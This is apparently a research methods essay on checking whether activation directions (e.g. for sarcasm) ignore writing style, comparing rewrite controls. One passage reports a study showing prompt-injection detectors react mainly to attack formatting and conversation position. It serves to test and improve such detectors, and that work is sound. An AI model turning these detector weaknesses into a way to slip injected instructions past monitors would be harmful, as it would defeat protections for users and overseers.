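| Predicted effect of drift (a × rated change) | −2.5 | +1.8 |
| Observed change in projection | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Surface effect (observed − predicted) | 0 | −2.0 |

Drift in meaning explains the whole fall in the projection on direction A, so style doesn't affect that projection. The drift should have raised the projection on direction B by 1.8, but it fell by 0.2, so formal style lowered it by 2.0.

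The raters' scale can be inaccurate as long as it changes every difference by the same proportion. If they report 80% of every true difference, the value of a for direction B comes out at 0.75 and the rated gain at 2.4, so the product is still 1.8. A bias against formal writing does not cancel in this way. If raters take a point off every formal post, they report a loss of 3.5 for direction A, and the adjustment produces a false surface effect of +1.

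Stray cues can also distort the ladder. Suppose the stronger versions contain a stock phrase such as "Oh, how wonderful", which adds 1.8 to direction B's projection. Moving from 6 to 9 then raises the projection by 3.6, so a appears to be 1.2 instead of 0.6. Changing the situation is safer than asking a model to make the post more sarcastic, because the model may add such phrases.

### When the straight line is wrong

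Two versions always lie on a straight line, so a ladder needs at least three to show whether a is constant. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) has a score for a similar purpose. It steers a language model toward a concept by increasing amounts, measures the concept's intensity in the resulting text and calculates

score = |slope| × range of intensity / average distance from the fitted line

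The score is high if intensity rises steadily and low if it levels off early. The paper measures intensity from the model's own activations. That would be circular in a test of a direction, but a researcher could instead apply the formula to projections plotted against human ratings.

If a direction's projection levels off as sarcasm gets stronger, the adjusted surface effect can be well off. Suppose direction B's projection rises by 0.6 per point up to a strength of 7 and by 0.2 per point after that. A ladder from 3 to 7 gives a = 0.6, which predicts a rise of 1.8 when sarcasm goes from 6 to 9. The true rise is 1.0, so the adjusted surface effect comes out as −2.8 instead of −2. To avoid this error, the ladder has to cover the same strengths as the rewrites.

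In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) examined whether sentiment follows a straight line in a sentence-embedding model. They built a direction from the most negative and most positive sentences in a corpus. Projections of sentences onto it had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 with human ratings, even when the direction came from a different corpus. But the neutral sentences lay to one side of the straight line between the negative and positive ones.

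A sideways bend doesn't affect projections onto the negative–positive line, but it does affect a direction built from neutral and positive texts. The usual recipe for a sarcasm direction is similar. In an exaggerated example, negative texts are at (0, 0), neutral ones at (1, 1) and positive ones at (2, 0). The direction from neutral to positive is (1, −1), and the three groups' projections onto it are 0, 0 and 2. So a is zero over the lower half of the scale and large over the upper half.

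Some concepts are also hard to rate. Lyngbaek and colleagues tested arousal, the intensity of an emotion, in two corpora. In one, agreement between raters was 0.25 (1 is perfect) and the correlation between projections and ratings was 0.36. In the other, agreement was 0.82 and the correlation was 0.65. The corpora differ in other ways too, but a ladder for a concept like arousal would probably need many more ratings.

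### Comparing texts of equal strength

Matching texts by strength avoids assuming a linear relationship between strength and projection. Direction B's formal rewrites have a strength of 9 and an average projection of 5.4. Informal posts that people also rate at 9 have an average projection of 7.4. The difference of 2.0 is the effect of style at that strength.

The two groups have to overlap. If the originals average 6, few of them reach 9. For toxicity, the groups may not overlap at all, because rewriting removes nearly all of the toxicity. The upper rungs of a strength ladder can supply the missing informal texts.

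Random rating errors leave some drift after matching. A post rated 9 in a group that averages 6 was probably rated too high partly by chance, so its true strength is likely to be lower. With the reliability of 0.84 from the earlier example, and the same spread in both groups, matching removes about 84% of the drift's effect. Direction A still has a false effect of 0.4 instead of 2.5, and direction B's effect is 1.7 instead of 2.

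The matched posts may also differ in topic, since they are separate posts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) addresses a similar problem with images of handwritten 2s and 3s, where pairs with the same stroke width and style are hard to find. It pairs the two groups so that the total distance between paired embeddings is as small as possible. This assumes that embedding distance reflects properties other than the digit, such as stroke width and style. A researcher could pair formal and informal posts of equal rated strength in the same way, which would at least bring their topics closer together.

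### Rewriting without changing the style

In a placebo rewrite, the rewriter rewords an informal post but keeps it informal, so any change in projection comes from the rewriting, not from formality. If direction A's projection falls from 6 to 3.5 in the placebo rewrites as well as in the formal ones, formality did not cause the drop.

The placebo can also reveal hidden dependence on style. If the rewriter makes the sarcasm blatant whenever it rewords a post, direction B's projection rises from 5.6 in the original to 7.4 in the placebo version. The formal version's projection is 5.4, which is only 0.2 below the original but 2.0 below the placebo, and 2.0 is the true effect. Rewriting a text twice uses a similar comparison, but the placebo method needs only one rewrite per version.

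Comparing against the placebo may not remove the whole error, because rewording may be easier than formalising. If the rewriter removes 0.5 points of sarcasm from the placebo and 2.5 from the formal version, direction A still has a false effect of 2. The placebo instruction should therefore require about as much rewording as the real one, so a request to fix the grammar would not be enough.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one prompt into a model's processing of another. Copying a prompt's activations back into the model's processing of the same prompt should change almost nothing. The paper also requires an effect to exceed those of suitable controls, because a difference from an untouched baseline is too easy to produce.

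Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give a good example of a placebo, although they tested models' answers and not activation directions. Their models had to find the step at which an AI agent made a mistake. In one dataset, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of 311 records. Xu and Gao suspected that models trained on these records relied on the stopping point, so they added a generic sentence to every step after the mistake. One trained model lost 59.2 points of accuracy and another lost 1.3. As a placebo, they added the same sentence to every step before the mistake, which did not change where the reasoning stopped. The first model gained 0.3 points and the second model's accuracy did not change. The sentence itself was harmless, so its position must have caused the large loss.

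Another control in the same study is less convincing. A model reworded the reasoning at the faulty step or, as a control, at the step before it. Xu and Gao then measured how far a word-based classifier scored the faulty step above the highest-scoring other step. This margin averaged 3.67. It fell by 1.55 when the model reworded the faulty step and by 0.27 when it reworded the control step. But the faulty step's score always affects the margin, whereas the control step's score affects it only when that step is the highest-scoring other step, before or after rewording. The control edit therefore couldn't change the margin as easily as the real edit could.

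### Rewriting texts that lack the concept

The researcher can also give plain posts the same formal rewrite. These posts have almost no sarcasm to lose, so any change in their projections should come from style. With informal plain posts at a strength of 1, the changes are:

| | Sarcastic posts | Plain posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Direction B | −0.2 | −2.0 | +1.8 |

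The plain posts give the surface effect, and the difference gives the effect of drift. These results match the ladder's and require no ratings.

These comparisons assume that the rewriter adds no sarcasm to the plain posts and that the change in style affects sarcastic and plain posts equally. The second assumption is doubtful for sarcasm, because sarcastic posts tend to contain more capitals and emoticons, so formalising them removes more.

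Dilution by polite padding can also look like drift, because it lowers the projections of sarcastic posts but not those of plain ones. The researcher should therefore compare the posts' lengths before attributing the lower projections to drift.

### Keeping the surface and removing the concept

An opposite edit removes the concept and keeps the surface features. For example, changing "1 follower" to "a million followers" in the tweet "With 1 follower I must be AWESOME :P" makes it a sincere boast but keeps the capitals and the emoticon.

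Suppose such edits lower the sarcasm from 6 to 1. The projection onto direction A falls by 5 and the projection onto direction B falls by 3, while the projection onto a direction that responds only to informal style doesn't change. Direction B's original gap was 5, so the other 2 points came from style. If some sarcasm survives the edit, a direction that responds to sarcasm will look less sensitive to it than it is.

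For some concepts, the edit can be a swap of roles. *Before the Choice* (2026) tests whether a detector can read information about a path that a model did not take. Two places lie on that path. In one version of the world, the first leads toward a reward and the second to a dead end. In the other version, they swap roles. The labels and the model's chosen action stay the same. A detector that always outputs the same place is right for one version and wrong for the other, so it scores 50%.

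*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) applied this kind of matching to detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a file or email that an AI agent reads. In the usual evaluation, linear detectors on the activations of six open models had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, and a classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached 0.91 to 0.98.

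Kale and Vishwanath then compared different texts at the same point in the same task. The last column shows the median over the six models, for applications that the detectors knew from training:

| What the agent reads | Attacker's request | Attack formatting | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's request as plain text | Yes | No | 98% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | No | Yes | 98% |
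| A harmless instruction to a human reader | No | No | 90% |
| The usual content with nothing added | No | No | 80% |

The 98% in the top row is weak evidence that the detectors recognise attacks without their formatting, because the figure for harmless instructions in the same place is 90%.

The detectors' median AUROC for separating attacks from the usual content was 0.87, so they responded to something in the attacks. An attack adds both a request and its formatting, so this comparison can't show what they responded to. Comparing attacks with the harmless notice is better because the notice has the same formatting.

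Drift is not a serious worry in this study because the researchers inserted fixed texts instead of asking a model to rewrite the prompt. In a check on four of the models, 85 to 89% of the attacked prompts matched the clean ones token for token apart from the injection.

Adding these harmless texts to the training data reduced false alarms mainly on texts of the same kind. False alarms on the usual content fell from 57% to 22% when the training data included clean prompts from the same points in the conversation, but only to 45% with as many clean prompts from other points. With either addition, the detectors still flagged at least 89% of the harmless notices. Training on such notices cut the share flagged from 96% to 12%.

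Even the improvement for formatting was partly limited to the format used in training. Kale and Vishwanath's final detectors flagged 11% of harmless notices in the training format, but 49% of harmless notices in two other attack formats. A matched text tests only for the surface feature it matches, so testing for similar features requires separate matched texts.

### Edits written by people

Before models could rewrite text reliably, researchers paid people to do it. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) began with 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers changed the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the noise, and tried to keep everything else the same. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, each labeled by five people. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended one. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) later used the collection to study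 how language models' hidden states represent these opinions.

In a rewrite test, comparing human edits with a model's edits shows which effects come from the way the model rewrites text. If a post's projection falls from 6 to 3.5 when a model makes it formal, but people can make it formal without lowering the projection, formality alone didn't cause the drop.

People don't necessarily make small edits. The edit distances in the collection cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, where 0 means an unchanged text, so many reviews changed a great deal. The labels for each aspect were only positive, negative or not mentioned, so they could not show that an editor had turned "superb" into "decent".

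The collection also shows why every post in a strength ladder should have every version. Changing the food from bad to good raised the overall rating by 1.84 stars on average. Changing it from bad to not mentioned raised the rating by 1.37 stars, and changing it from not mentioned to good corresponds to a further 1.02, for a total of 2.39. The two results would have to agree if all three averages came from the same set of edited reviews, but they differ by more than half a star because the sets were different.

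Abraham and colleagues also found support for matching when they compared several ways of predicting how an edit would change a sentiment classifier's output. The best method overall was to find another real review with the desired combination of opinions and use the classifier's output for that review. It outperformed a method based on concept directions.

*LIBERTy* (2026) replaces the human editors with an explicit causal model that determines how concepts produce a text. The researcher changes one concept in the causal model and generates the text again. This saves the cost of human edits, but the language model that writes the texts can still express a concept too strongly or too weakly.

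### Looking at individual posts

The projections that a researcher already has can reveal some drift without new texts or ratings. These are direction B's projections for five posts with strengths of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9:

| Version | Projections | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal originals | 3.8, 5.0, 5.6, 6.2, 7.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Formal, same sarcasm | 1.8, 3.0, 3.6, 4.2, 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
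| Formal, blatant sarcasm | 5.4, 4.8, 6.0, 5.4, 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

In the bottom row, the average fell by only 0.2, but the changes in individual posts range from +1.6 to −2.0. The posts also no longer rank in the same order, and their values are much closer together. A direction that ignored style would not produce this pattern if the rewriter had preserved the sarcasm.

Weakening can also leave a pattern in the projections. If the rewriter halves each post's distance from 1, direction A's projection falls by 1 for the mildest post and by 4 for the strongest, whereas a constant effect of style would lower every projection by the same amount.

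Regression to the mean produces a milder version of both patterns. If a quarter of the variance in the original projections is noise that the rewrite replaces, each extra point in the original projection goes with an extra fall of 0.25 points on average, even after faithful rewriting. Placebo rewrites show roughly how much reshuffling is normal. Looking at individual posts can't reveal drift that is the same for all of them, such as a loss of 2.5 points in each.

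### Comparisons without a rewriter

Some designs keep the text fixed and change what surrounds it. Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, then placed byte-identical task texts inside all 36 combinations. No model rewrote the tasks, so changes in their meaning cannot explain why directions from different combinations disagreed. Of the variance in the directions, 27.3% was shared by all combinations. The wording of the evaluation announcement accounted for 39.9%, and that of the ordinary-use announcement for 31.5%.

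When Noël changed only the wording of the ordinary-use announcement, the correlation between model size and the detector's score across four models reversed, from +0.94 to −0.82. Adding more task texts would not have prevented this, because a direction built from a single task already had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction built from all the tasks. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs at least about nine combinations of wording.

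With this design, raters would have to judge whether the announcements, rather than the tasks, mean the same thing. One announcement might describe an exam and another an audit, and activations along a direction that tracked the concept closely could reasonably differ between the two.

Unlike sarcasm, a few concepts, such as numbers, dates and units, can be written in another form without changing the meaning. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared numbers written as digits and as words, such as "17" and "seventeen". They looked at individual neurons that respond most strongly to numbers in the middle of a range. In three families of models, the correlation between a neuron's responses to the two formats averaged 0.59 to 0.70. For random neurons it was 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the apparent agreement was not specific to number neurons.

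### Does code offer a cleaner test?

A researcher can check much of a program's meaning by running it. Ribeiro and colleagues made their faulty programs by putting small faults into correct ones. They kept only rewrites that failed in the same way, which left 9,585 for one set of programming tasks and 1,262 for another. Including these rewrites only slightly lowered a direction's accuracy at separating correct programs from faulty versions, from 83.3% to 81.7% on one set and from 71.6% to 71.1% on the other.

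Weakening is a poor explanation for any change here, because a program that fails a test has not become slightly less faulty. But tests cover only some inputs, and the filter left rewrites for only 593 of 1,135 tasks in one set and 66 of 143 in the other. If the remaining programs were the easiest to rewrite, the result may not apply to the others.

The experiment also differs from a rewrite test in two ways. Ribeiro and colleagues rebuilt the direction with the rewrites included, whereas a rewrite test projects each program onto the same direction before and after rewriting. The model rewrote only faulty programs, so traces of its style could have helped identify them. Rewriting the correct programs too would remove that clue.

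The direction was stable under rewriting but was not a reliable way to identify correct programs. Ribeiro and colleagues built one direction from the faulty copies and another from separately written attempts, then used each to pick the one correct program out of four such attempts. On the larger set of tasks, the direction from faulty copies succeeded 19.6% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the direction from separate attempts succeeded 56.7% of the time. Choosing a better layer raised the 19.6% to 32.9%. On the smaller set, the difference was slight, with 47.6% for the direction from faulty copies and 52.8% for the other. Using code makes it easier to rule out drift in meaning, but a direction can pass this test and still only distinguish a program from a damaged copy of itself.

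### What each comparison can miss

| Control | Error it can reveal | Pattern to expect | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength ladder with ratings | Both false verdicts | Drift accounts for the fall, or predicts a rise that did not occur | Raters' bias against a style; stray cues in the stronger versions |
| Matching on rated strength | Both false verdicts | The difference disappears, or appears, at equal strength | Groups that don't overlap; noisy ratings |
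| Placebo rewrite | Both false verdicts | Projections change although the style does not | Drift that occurs only when the style changes |
| Same rewrite of plain texts | Both false verdicts | Only the sarcastic texts fall, or only the plain ones | Dilution; unequal amounts of style to remove |
| Opposite edit | False invariance verdict | Projections stay high after the concept has gone | Traces of the concept that survive the edit |
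| Human edits | Both false verdicts | Human and model rewrites have different effects | Drift in the human edits |
| Individual projections | Mainly false invariance verdict | Stable average, but less spread and a new order | Equal drift in every text |
| Fixed text, varied wrappers | False invariance verdict | Directions change with the wrapper | Wrappers that differ in meaning |
| Code with tests | Both false verdicts | The result changes once the researcher discards rewrites that behave differently | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |

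For most concepts, I wouldn't rely on a single row. Using a ladder with ratings and applying the same rewrite to plain texts make a good pair, because they estimate the surface effect from different assumptions. If the two estimates disagree, at least one assumption is wrong.

### Deciding in advance what counts as invariance

A claim of invariance needs a margin, which is the largest surface effect the researcher would still call negligible. Points of concept strength are a convenient unit for it. If an error of half a point of sarcasm is acceptable in a detector, the margin for direction B is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

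The researcher then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the surface effect after adjusting for drift. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the data support invariance. If the whole interval lies outside, they support dependence on style. If the interval lies partly inside and partly outside, the result is undecided.

The interval has to include the uncertainty in a and in the ratings as well as in the projections. If a is 0.6 ± 0.1, the rated gain is 3 ± 0.3 and the observed change is −0.2 ± 0.05, direction B's surface effect is between about −2.35 and −1.65, well outside the margin.

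Xu and Gao's results show why the margin has to be set first. Rewording the faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by +1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +4.9, which supports invariance with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. Compared with rewording the control step, the change was +3.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +7.0, which doesn't support invariance with either margin. Both intervals include zero. Xu and Gao conclude in their main text that rewording the faulty step left accuracy nearly unchanged, but their data are compatible with a gain of almost 5 points. In their appendix, they say more cautiously that accuracy did not change detectably.

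Wu and colleagues are similarly careful about whether larger models are easier to steer along a concept direction. They estimated a slope of +0.31 per doubling in size, with an interval from −0.11 to +0.73. They report no detectable trend but decline to call the effect constant, because the interval includes moderate slopes.

### How much drift would overturn the verdict?

The researcher should also report the amount of drift that would change the conclusion. For a verdict of dependence based on a fall in projection, it is

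drift needed = (observed fall − margin) / a

Direction A fell by 2.5. With a margin of half a point, a loss of at least (2.5 − 0.5)/1 = 2.0 points of sarcasm would bring the surface effect within the margin. Raters found a loss of 2.5 points, so the verdict does not hold.

For a verdict of invariance, the question is how much hidden gain would push the surface effect past the margin:

drift needed = (margin − observed fall) / a

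Direction B's projection fell by 0.2 and its margin is 0.3, so a gain of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, is enough. In the earlier example, 100 posts with three ratings per version measured drift only to within about 0.3 points, so those ratings could not have supported the claim even if they had shown no drift. The researcher would need about 350 posts under the same assumptions, and more after allowing for uncertainty in the projections.

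In a related approach, *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the effect of one property of a text and measures how sensitive that estimate is to bias from other language the analysis failed to capture.

Readers can apply a rough version of this check to published results that come without ratings. In the linear model, if style doesn't affect a direction's activations, rewriting shrinks the original gap by the same proportion as it shrinks the difference in concept strength. A loss of a tenth of that difference could easily go unnoticed, but a reader could probably see a loss of nine tenths in a handful of rewrites.
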